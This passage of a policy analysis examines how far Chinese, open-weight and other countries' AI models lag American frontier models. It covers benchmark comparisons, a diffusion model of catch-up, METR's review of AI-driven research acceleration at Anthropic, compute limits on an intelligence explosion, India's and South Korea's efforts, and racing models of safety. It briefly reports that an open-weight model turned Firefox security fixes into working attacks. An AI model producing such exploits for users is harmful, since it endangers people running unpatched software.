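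DeepSeek described V4 Pro as roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were then 7 and 11 weeks old. Using the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb put V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, the smallest open-weight lag in that analysis. The US government's CAISI found that V4 Pro did worse than DeepSeek reported. The Decoder suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and points out that the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady gap. Both DeepSeek and the US government have reasons to prefer their own result, but CAISI's finding is what one would expect from the pattern on private tests.

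CAISI's and Epoch AI's estimates differ partly because they start counting from different dates. CAISI's eight months run from the release of GPT-5. On Epoch AI's scores, no American model clearly beat GPT-5 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. If V4 Pro equalled GPT-5, Epoch AI's rule would count from November and give a lag of about five months instead of eight.

V4 Pro nearly matched the top American models in mathematics and was weakest in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and programming. Epoch AI has since found a similar weakness in cybersecurity. Its *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a cybersecurity-only version of the ECI, was six to seven months behind. It also reported a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

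A model that lags by six months can still do harm. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

### Kimi K3 on different measures

Kimi K3 looked like either a frontier model or a model six months out of date, depending on the measure. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world in July 2026. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released newer models. These rankings don't measure how far ahead the higher-ranked models are.

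Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 tests. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the tests covered vision or agent tasks and none covered cybersecurity, biology or very long documents. On FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI runs, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

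Using early results, scaling01 calculated an ECI score of 155.5 for K3, which falls between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on February 5, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5. K3 came out on July 16, so it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Accounting for uncertainty in the score widens that range to about three to seven months. The score's 90% interval ran from 153.9, about the level of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, to 158.2, the level of GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

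Other observers gave similar figures. Interconnects estimated that K3 had cut the gap to perhaps three to five months, from a previous gap that was debated but put at six to nine. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi put the lag at at least four months and guessed six, adding that K3 was impressive but exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

All these figures are based on when American models were as good as K3. Estimating when a Chinese model will be as good as the current leader requires a forecast. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to selected partners on April 7, would score 161, or 5.5 points more than K3. Moonshot's models had been gaining 13.8 points a year. At that rate, Moonshot would need nearly five months to gain 5.5 points and would reach 161 in December, about eight months after Mythos Preview came out.

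The full forecast's central estimates were 8.6 months for Moonshot and 8.8 for Z.ai, with a plausible range of roughly 7 to 12 months. The forward-looking lag is longer because Mythos Preview was such a large advance on earlier American models. This lag also differs from the time needed to catch up, because the leader keeps improving.

The forecast now looks slightly too pessimistic. In Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Fable 5, whose ECI of 160 is close to the estimate for Mythos Preview. K3.1 Pro came out 6.5 months after Mythos Preview. However, the comparison uses a different index, and K3.1 Pro did much worse when Artificial Analysis switched to private tests.

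### Unreleased models and release dates

Every published lag depends on when companies choose to release their models. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, though scaling01 warns that it may not have been the version that partners received in April. The public got a model of similar ability, Fable 5, on June 9. When K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5's score in October, it was 4.5 months behind the public release, 6.5 months behind the partners' version and perhaps eight months behind Anthropic's in-house version.

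Chinese developers may hold models back too, which would make their true lag shorter. But scaling01 thinks American companies test for safety much more thoroughly before release, which could add a month to their true lead. According to the same analysis, American companies may also have been holding back their strongest models in mid-2026 because of legal uncertainty over models that could help with cyberattacks or weapons.

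A secret advance affects some measures of the gap sooner than others. In late April 2026, the best released American model on the ECI was 7.8 points ahead of the best Chinese one, Kimi K2.6. Including Mythos Preview raises the gap to 9.4 points but doesn't change the backward-looking lag, which depends only on when American models passed the level that Chinese models have now reached. This lag is the usual measure, but it gives poor early warning of a leader pulling away. If an American company made a large advance in private, the lag wouldn't change until a Chinese model approached the new level.

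The lag also rises and falls with release dates. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model on the ECI has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the typical model has stayed there for only about seven weeks. A Chinese model released just before the next American one will look close to the frontier, then much further behind a few weeks later. K3.1 Pro's lag grew by 29 days in 29 days because no better open-weight model came out.

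### The trend

The strongest evidence that the gap is narrowing comes from tests of agents and programming. By scaling01's calculation, Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 if recent trends continue. When the same calculation uses the ECI instead, Chinese models never catch up.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox and advocates open models, measured the gap by the length of task that models can complete. According to Tom's Hardware, it estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months, but found that their task length was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But if the task length of closed models doubles every four months, as scaling01 estimates for software tasks, open-weight models would hardly gain on them.

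| Measure | Whose lag | Size | Date | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes, Stanford HAI | Chinese | 39 points | March 2026 | Wider than in February 2025 |
| Arena votes, Stanford HAI | Open-weight | 49 points | March 2026 | Wider than in August 2024 |
| ECI, Epoch AI | Chinese | 7 months on average | 2023 to 2025 | Ranged from 4 to 14 months |
| ECI, Epoch AI | Open-weight | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | January to May 2026 | Slightly wider than before |
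| CAISI tests, The Decoder | Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 8 months | Spring 2026 | Widening |
| ECI, scaling01 | Chinese (Kimi K3) | 4.4 to 5.3 months | July 2026 | No catch-up expected |
| Task length, Tom's Hardware | Open-weight | 4.4 months | September 2026 | Narrowing |
| Cybersecurity ECI, Epoch AI | Open-weight | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | No trend given |
| Progress Index, Raschka | Open-weight | 3 months | December 2026 | Up and down since 2024 |

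In the second half of 2026, the best Chinese models were probably still three to five months behind released American models on broad tests. They were probably further behind on private tests and in cybersecurity, perhaps by six months or more.

There is also little sign that the gap is steadily widening. The Chinese lag is much shorter than the 14 months it was in May 2024, but since early 2025 it has risen and fallen with each release. On Epoch AI's revised capability scores, the best released American model led the best Chinese one by about eight points in both December 2025 and late April 2026, and Kimi K3 briefly cut the lead to under five. CAISI's finding of a widening gap deserves some weight because its tests are harder to prepare for, but the finding concerns one Chinese model from April, and Moonshot has since released two stronger ones.

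This judgment covers only released models, so a lead in unreleased models could still be growing. But Anthropic's forecast of a 12 to 24 month American lead by 2028 would require a sharp break from the recent trend.

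## Whether AI that does AI research lets a leader pull away

An American lead of 12 to 24 months would require a break from the recent trend, and the most likely cause is automated AI research. If better models speed up the work of building the next ones, a leader gets faster as it advances. But its followers also have more to learn from it, so the leader pulls away only if its own models speed it up more than this learning speeds up its followers.

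### The gap at which a race settles

The model behind Gan's rule for catch-up time describes this contest with one equation:

follower's speed = a + δG.

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader moves at a steady speed v, the gap changes each month by

v − a − δG.

While the gap is small, little knowledge leaks and the leader draws away. As the gap grows, the follower has more to learn and speeds up. The gap stops changing once both move at the same speed, which happens at

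G = (v − a)/δ.

Gan states this result as a gap in capability. Dividing it by the leader's speed gives the lag, because the lag is the time the leader took to cover that distance:

lag = (1 − a/v)/δ.

The ratio a/v can't fall below zero, so the settled lag can't exceed 1/δ months, however fast the leader moves. In Gan's main scenario δ is 0.106, so the limit is about 9.4 months. Halving the diffusion rate δ would double the limit to about 19 months.

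Suppose that the follower's own research yields 2 points a month on some scale of ability.

| Leader's speed | Settled gap | Settled lag | Settled lag with half the diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points a month | 75 points | 7.5 months | 15.1 months |
| 20 points a month | 170 points | 8.5 months | 17.0 months |
| 40 points a month | 358 points | 9.0 months | 17.9 months |

When the leader's speed quadruples, the gap grows almost fivefold, but the lag grows by less than a month and a half.

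Before the gap settles, the lag can shrink even as the gap grows. Suppose the gap is steady at 75 points when the leader doubles its speed from 10 points a month to 20. Six months later the gap has grown to 120 points, but the lag has fallen from 7.5 months to 6, because the follower has just reached the level the leader was at when it sped up. During those six months, anyone who tracked only the lag would think the follower was catching up. The lag then climbs slowly toward 8.5 months.

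The follower's lag also stays limited if the leader keeps accelerating. If the leader's speed doubles every year and the follower does no research of its own, the lag settles at about 7.5 months, while the capability gap doubles every year. Because the leader has made most of its gains recently, even an enormous gap represents only a few months of its progress.

The equation also suggests that secrecy lengthens a lag more than an advantage in chips does. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. Parrack estimates that the United States has a ninefold advantage in compute, which on Gan's assumption would make American research three times as fast as Chinese research and lead to a steady lag of 6.3 months. Raising the advantage to 25 to 1 would make American research five times as fast but lengthen the lag to only 7.5 months. Chip controls may lengthen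 the lag more than this suggests, since a follower also needs chips to train models with the methods it learns.

### What the ceiling depends on

None of these numbers was measured. Gan chose δ to fit the AI Futures Project's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time. In a simpler version of the model, with constant speeds, the ceiling is just over four months if the starting lag is four months, and nearly 14 months if it is eight.

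A more serious weakness is that the equation keeps δ constant. A company whose AI systems make most of its discoveries might publish little and release none of its best models, so rivals would have less to copy. Its human staff would also know less about what works, so rivals would gain less by hiring them. Theft could have the opposite effect, because a follower that stole a model able to do research would gain much of the leader's ability at once, instead of closing a tenth of the gap each month.

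Anthropic already withholds what it knows about speeding up its research. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speedup risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In Gan's model, if the diffusion rate δ starts at 0.106, the United States would have to cut diffusion by at least 21% for a lasting lead of 12 months, and by at least 61% for 24 months. Those cuts are smaller than ChinaTalk's estimate implies, because in the model a slower follower that learned nothing from the leader would fall behind without limit.

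The race may also end before the gap settles. In Gan's scenario, the leader takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress speeds up along the way, so the leader covers only 29% of the distance in the first 12 months but the second half in about three months. A follower six months behind would have covered only 29% when the leader finished, much as in Bostrom's example. A ceiling on the lag therefore does little to help a follower if the decisive stretch takes only a few months.

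### Evidence that progress has sped up

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, sent a small team to Anthropic for 11 weeks. The team examined test scores for unreleased models and data on compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

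METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, according to extracts quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

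METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current speedup, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

Anthropic has set an early warning threshold, which Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. The company said in August that its models had not reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models already had.

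Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, when signs of rapid progress could raise its valuation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

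Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The 1.4 figure matters most for the gap between countries, because part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its American rivals, as the writer Ramez Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam also reports an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

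Tests of released models suggest a smaller effect. IFP reports that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own tests did. The gap between countries also showed no obvious change, at about eight points in both December 2025 and late April 2026. By Gan's equation, the gap would have grown by about 60% in six months if the American frontier had doubled its speed in October 2025 and nothing else had changed.

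One explanation is that most of the acceleration was in models the public had not yet seen. thezvi reports that adding Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. Another explanation is that Chinese developers sped up too. Followers can also use AI to do research, and Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using Claude this way. If both sides double the speed of their own research, the capability gap eventually settles at twice its previous size, but the follower remains the same amount of time behind.

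### Which parts of research AI can do

METR also measures time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. METR (2026) had earlier found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A leader six months ahead would have a time horizon 1.8 times its rival's at the old rate and 3.2 times at the new one.

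Besides long programming tasks, research requires deciding which experiments are worth running, and METR found models much weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Developers can most easily train models on work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, because reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, and warned that the speedup might not be general. Choosing a research direction gives no such signal, or only after months.

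Internal company records show rapid improvement from a lower base. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. OpenAI says people remain central to its research.

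These figures suggest that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than in METR's tests, perhaps by a factor of ten. Naam finds a larger gap at the stricter standard of 80% success, estimating task lengths of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Forecasts based on test scores imply lengths more than 30 times greater. Some of the difference arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the work may be up to ten times faster. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

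One experiment at Anthropic suggests that AI can also find good ideas of its own. According to IFP, the company's models spent five to seven days proposing and testing ideas on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with similar time improved it by 23%. The problem came with a measure of success, so the models could check which ideas worked. Two researchers are also a very small comparison group.

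AI's weak judgment matters because the discoveries that widen a lead are the large ones, like the tenfold compute multipliers Amodei describes. For now, AI mostly helps people test their own ideas faster. That could still widen the gap, because a company that tests twice as many ideas will find more good ones, and because the help is expensive. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and the top tenth by usage each used at least $23,000 worth. A follower with a tenth of the compute could not give as many researchers this much AI.

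### Whether chips would limit an acceleration

AI research might speed up much further even if nobody built another chip. Researchers call this a software-only intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought breaks the process into three steps. Better models supply more research labor, the labor adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better models. The process accelerates only if the combined effect of these steps is strong enough.

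Suppose the first doubling of AI ability takes 12 months, and each doubling also doubles the research effort. If each new doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7, so progress accelerates. If each needs 2.5 times as much work, the second takes 15 months and progress slows.

Scarce chips could turn the first case into the second. Researchers need chips to run experiments, so doubling the labor may not double the research. If doubling ability raised the total effort by only 40%, the second doubling in the first case would take nearly 13 months instead of 9, and the acceleration would not start.

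Davidson says some economists hold a strong version of this view, in which extra labor makes little difference unless compute also grows faster. He thinks METR's finding rules this version out, because the pace of progress had roughly doubled without compute growing any faster. His argument depends on METR being right that AI labor caused most of the speedup, and it is much weaker if Imas and Garicano are right about other inputs.

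A limit could still appear later, which Davidson has always found more plausible than an early one. Suppose a project takes ten days, with eight spent on the researchers' own work and two on running experiments on chips. If AI makes the researchers' part ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 days. Even if AI made that part instantaneous, the project would still take two days, so research could never go more than five times faster.

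The limit may be lower, judging by Anthropic's internal polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. The company's progress had only doubled. If these numbers are taken literally and the work is divided as in the example, AI had not sped up about 45% of the research process at all. Further productivity gains could then raise the pace to at most about 2.2 times its old level.

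There are good reasons not to take them literally. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Better AI might also choose more informative experiments or find ways to run them on fewer chips, which would shorten the part of the project that the example treats as fixed. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

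Davidson raises another possible limit. Some methods may work only in very large training runs, so researchers could not discover or use them without more compute. AI systems would then run short of improvements to find at the current scale, however good they were at research.

A shortage of chips would slow the leader, but it could also make the leader harder to catch. If research depends heavily on experiments, a follower with a ninth of the leader's compute can't make up the difference with clever AI researchers. If it depends mainly on AI labor and good ideas, a follower that obtained a strong research model could start the same acceleration a few months later with fewer chips. The leader would then have to turn its head start into a decisive advantage before the follower caught up.

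### Forecasts of an acceleration

Several forecasters brought their dates forward after METR's report. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasters now all think AI able to take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously expected it around 2030. thezvi gives it somewhat less than an even chance of arriving in 2027. The project's forecasters also put the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

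The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November 2026, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Computers can check answers in mathematics, so this progress is weaker evidence about the parts of research that need judgment.

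The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait and has long doubted that better software alone could set off an intelligence explosion. IFP also cautions that fully automating AI research might only keep progress at its current rate.

The earliest forecasts are less independent of one another than they look. The AI Futures Project's forecasters named METR's report as the biggest influence on their new dates, and nobody outside METR and Anthropic can examine most of the evidence behind that report. The forecasters' agreement with METR therefore adds little to METR's judgment. The evidence from released models and from OpenAI's records is much stronger for a faster pace of research than for a runaway acceleration within a year.

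Davidson thinks the evidence doesn't settle whether there will be an intelligence explosion, but that full automation would make AI progress two to three times faster even without one. If followers kept learning from the leader at Gan's rate, a speedup of that size would widen the gap in ability considerably but still leave them less than ten months behind. If the wait is longer, as Erdil expects, they would have more time to keep learning. If the AI Futures Project is right, a follower six months behind in 2027 could run out of time before the leader's discoveries reached it.

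## Whether India and other newcomers can reach the frontier

A follower six months behind may keep pace with an accelerating leader by learning from it, but developers outside the United States and China mostly start further back. Developers in India, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates build their own models, partly to avoid depending on those two countries. South Korea has shown that a small team can build a fairly strong model for little money, but none of the four countries is on course to reach the frontier.

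### Building, adapting and training from scratch

A country without a leading developer can get AI in three ways. Its companies can build applications on a model that someone else runs, as when a farming advice app sends questions to Claude. They can download an open-weight model and train it further on local data. Or they can train their own model from scratch.

In May 2025 Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, released Sarvam-M, which it had adapted from a model by the French company Mistral. According to Business Standard's *Why Sarvam's new 105B model marks a shift in India's sovereign AI*, critics objected that this left India as dependent on foreign developers as before. Sarvam trained its next models from scratch.

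Suppose the frontier is at 60 points on a capability scale and gains 10 a year, while the best Chinese open-weight model stays 10 points behind. A country that adapts the Chinese model starts at 50 points but stays 10 behind the frontier for as long as the releases continue. A country that trains its own model might start at 20 points. If it gains 15 a year, it catches up with the adapted model after six years and with the frontier after eight.

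Adapting an existing model gives users a better model sooner, but only training from scratch can close the gap between a country's developers and the leaders. Applications can earn money to fund that training, but they don't have to improve the underlying model to do so.

Even a model trained from scratch usually borrows ideas. Sarvam's larger model, for example, uses a memory-saving design from DeepSeek (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*). When South Korea set up a competition for state support, it permitted foreign designs but required teams to train every part themselves. It disqualified the internet company Naver for using components from Alibaba's Qwen to process images and sound.

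### How much compute India has

The IndiaAI Mission, which the Indian government approved in March 2024, has a five-year budget of 10,372 crore rupees, or about $1.14 billion according to ServerNews' *Власти Индии закупят ещё 20 тыс. ускорителей NVIDIA*. Compute gets 44% of this and model building 19%, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, equivalent to the mission's entire five-year budget about every 15 hours.

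Private companies install the chips, and most of the government's money for compute subsidizes the Indian start-ups and researchers who rent them at about 72 cents an hour. The mission first planned for 10,000 chips. It had 38,000 by February 2026 and more than 45,000 by June. In February its chief executive, Abhishek Singh, told The Indian Express (*India's GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end*) that India should have roughly 100,000 by the end of the year.

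All of the mission's chips would use only a fraction of the power of one large American data center. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, estimate that 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips need under 2 megawatts. At that rate, the mission's 45,000 chips would draw less than 120 megawatts. The largest American data centers draw about a gigawatt, more than eight times as much.

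India also spreads its chips thinly. By August, the government had approved 9.3 million hours of chip time for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The full pool of 45,000 chips could supply those hours in under nine days. The total may leave out larger grants to model developers, but it suggests that Indian researchers use only part of the pool. The companies that own the chips are likely to offer capacity to foreign customers, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

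### What India has built

Sarvam AI announced two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026 and released their weights in March. The company says in *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* that it trained both entirely in India on the mission's chips.

On the tests Sarvam published, Sarvam 105B was about level with gpt-oss-120b, an American open-weight model of similar size. But Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) found a large gap, with Sarvam 105B scoring 18 and gpt-oss-120b scoring 33. Sarvam 30B scored 12, while GLM-4.7-Flash, a Chinese model of similar size, scored 30. Sarvam had improved a great deal on Sarvam-M, which scored 8, but an Indian company could already download a much stronger model.

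The index barely reflects Sarvam's main strength, which is working in Indian languages. Its models break Indian text into about a quarter as many pieces as other models, which makes them cheaper to run. In Sarvam's own test, which used another AI model to compare answers in Indian languages, Sarvam's answers were preferred 90% of the time. Co-founder Vivek Raghavan said at the summit that sovereignty matters "much more in AI than building the biggest models", according to Hindustan Times' *Sarvam rivals ChatGPT, Claude with AI models customised for India*.

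Sarvam upgraded its 105B model in November. Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that the company compares it to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models. As of late November, Artificial Analysis had not yet scored any Sarvam model on the current version of its index (*Sarvam*).

Other Indian developers are working on a smaller scale. BharatGen, a government-backed research consortium, also released models at the summit and hopes to export them to other developing countries. In November, the government presented EKA-1, a 26-billion-parameter model from Socket AI, and two smaller models from ZenteiQ. It emphasized that organizations could run the models offline. Kimi K3 has over 100 times as many parameters as EKA-1.

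At the summit, India's technology minister also announced an order for 20,000 more chips, and India joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chip and AI supply chains. Both should help India get chips, but neither makes its effort much larger.

India is also short of money and people. Sarvam had raised just over $50 million by February, when investors valued it at about $200 million and Anthropic at $380 billion. India loses more AI professionals to the United States than any other country does, according to the Stanford figures in The Dong-Ilbo's *South Korea advances in global AI race* (2026). In this case, hiring therefore moves knowledge toward the country that already leads. With its present budget, India will probably get steadily better models for its own languages while staying far behind the frontier.

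### South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates

Of the newcomers, South Korea has come closest to the frontier. Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 staff, trained its Motif 3 model from scratch on 768 chips. Kan and colleagues estimate that the compute cost about $15 million, including experiments. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports that the model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China.

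The South Korean government says the gap between the best Korean model and the leader narrowed from 19 points in January to 16 in August, according to 이's *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. But the August figure relies on Motif 3, and the government dropped its developer, Motif, from its competition on the same day, citing lower marks for usability. The next best team, Upstage, scored 10 points less, so the gap had grown to about 26 points among the teams the government still supports.

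Motif 3 came out in July but scored below GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025. If the January and August scores are comparable, it was more than six months behind. Kan and colleagues acknowledge that Motif may have tuned the model to the tests, but they still found its elimination baffling.

The South Korean government now plans to spend far more on one project. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that it will invest 4.7 trillion won, mostly in 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and that participating companies must match the sum. In December, parliament passed a 2027 budget with 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and training people (The Korea Times, *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year*, 2026). The project's stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models. If those models are still several months behind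 the frontier, South Korea could succeed and still trail the frontier by several months.

France's Mistral has much more money than Sarvam or Motif, but its results are no closer to the frontier than Motif's. Mistral Large 4 scored 26 on the new version of the index in late November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. In October, the leader had scored 58 on that version and the best Chinese model 46 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

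| Country | Model | Score | Leader's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Sarvam 105B | 18 in April | 51 in January | At least 33 points |
| South Korea | Motif 3 | 47 in August | 63 in August | 16 points |
| France | Mistral Large 4 | 26 in November | 58 in October | At least 32 points |

The French row uses harder tests, so its gap can't be compared directly with the other two.

The United Arab Emirates has plenty of capital and energy, but the Abu Dhabi university that released the reasoning model K2 Think in 2025 adapted it from Alibaba's Qwen. No Emirati model had matched Motif 3 by August 2026.

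### Dependence on American chips and Chinese models

All four countries rely on American chips. South Korea can pay for land, power and buildings, but its chip designers remain behind Nvidia. It does have bargaining power, because Samsung and SK Hynix make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. India has no comparable product. Washington can change the terms of access to American chips, as it did with its November rule on chip exports.

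Access to American models is also uncertain. Kan and colleagues report that the US government temporarily banned Claude Fable 5 and delayed two OpenAI releases, and they expect tighter restrictions. Chinese open-weight models are the obvious substitute. Even Mistral serves one, GLM-5.2, according to Artificial Analysis. But some come with conditions. A company that earns more than $20 million a year from hosting models must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot before offering Kimi K3.

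China's draft export controls of October 2026 exempt technology that developers have already published as open source, so existing open models would remain available. The greater risk is that Beijing or the companies stop the release of new models. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every four months, a country stuck with the same model for a year would fall behind by a further factor of eight.

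The best argument for training a model from scratch, even when the result is worse than a free download, is that it keeps a capable team together, so the country can carry on if the free releases stop. Motif's $15 million suggests that most governments could afford this, though that sum would not get them to the frontier.

### What newcomers could do for safety

Countries behind the frontier can still help with the less demanding kinds of cooperation, for example by hosting talks. India did so in February, when company heads, political leaders and researchers met in Delhi. A third country can bring American and Chinese researchers together without either government having to invite the other. However, a host can't make the two governments agree, and Beijing may doubt India's neutrality because India belongs to Pax Silica.

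Newcomers could also test models. Anyone can test an open-weight model without its developer's permission, and a few dozen of India's 45,000 chips would have enough memory to run Kimi K3. An Indian institute could check whether safeguards work as well in Hindi or Tamil as in English or Chinese, which would not involve the weapons knowledge that makes governments wary of joint testing. Its results might also be more widely believed. The Decoder suspected a political agenda behind the US government's low rating of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the same finding from an Indian or South Korean institute would be harder to dismiss. Newcomers would still need the companies' consent to test the strongest American models before release.

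Their third option is to bargain as customers and as hosts of data centers. India offers a tax holiday to foreign companies that build data centers there. South Korea has announced plans for 18.4 gigawatts of data centers by 2035, and Kan and colleagues expect much of that capacity to go to Anthropic or OpenAI. Either country could require a developer to publish safety test results before renting data center space or selling to the government.

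A country has the most influence over companies that need what it is offering. American developers need more compute, so South Korea's data centers give it some influence over them. Moonshot had more customers for K3 than it could serve, so the threat of losing one would have had little effect. Governments also compete for data centers, and a company that dislikes one country's conditions can build in another. India and South Korea would have more influence if they both asked for the same test results.

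## Whether a closer race makes developers less careful

Safety conditions like those India and South Korea could set matter most if competition would otherwise lead developers to skip precautions. Supporters of a large American lead think it would, and they expect the temptation to grow as rivals catch up. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of this, and two researchers have run an experiment in which people played rival companies. In most of the models, racing makes developers less careful. Their results differ on whether a close race is worse than an uneven one, and whether five competitors are worse than two.

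### How careful a leader can afford to be

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. That team's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

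A team values the possible outcomes as follows:

- 1 if it wins and its AI is safe;
- 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI is safe;
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it.

The number e measures enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth slightly less than s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team holds back if

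(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ,

which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without losing the race, so

leader's safety level = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With enmity at 0.8, the formula gives these results:

| Gap | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.8 or more | 1 | 0% |

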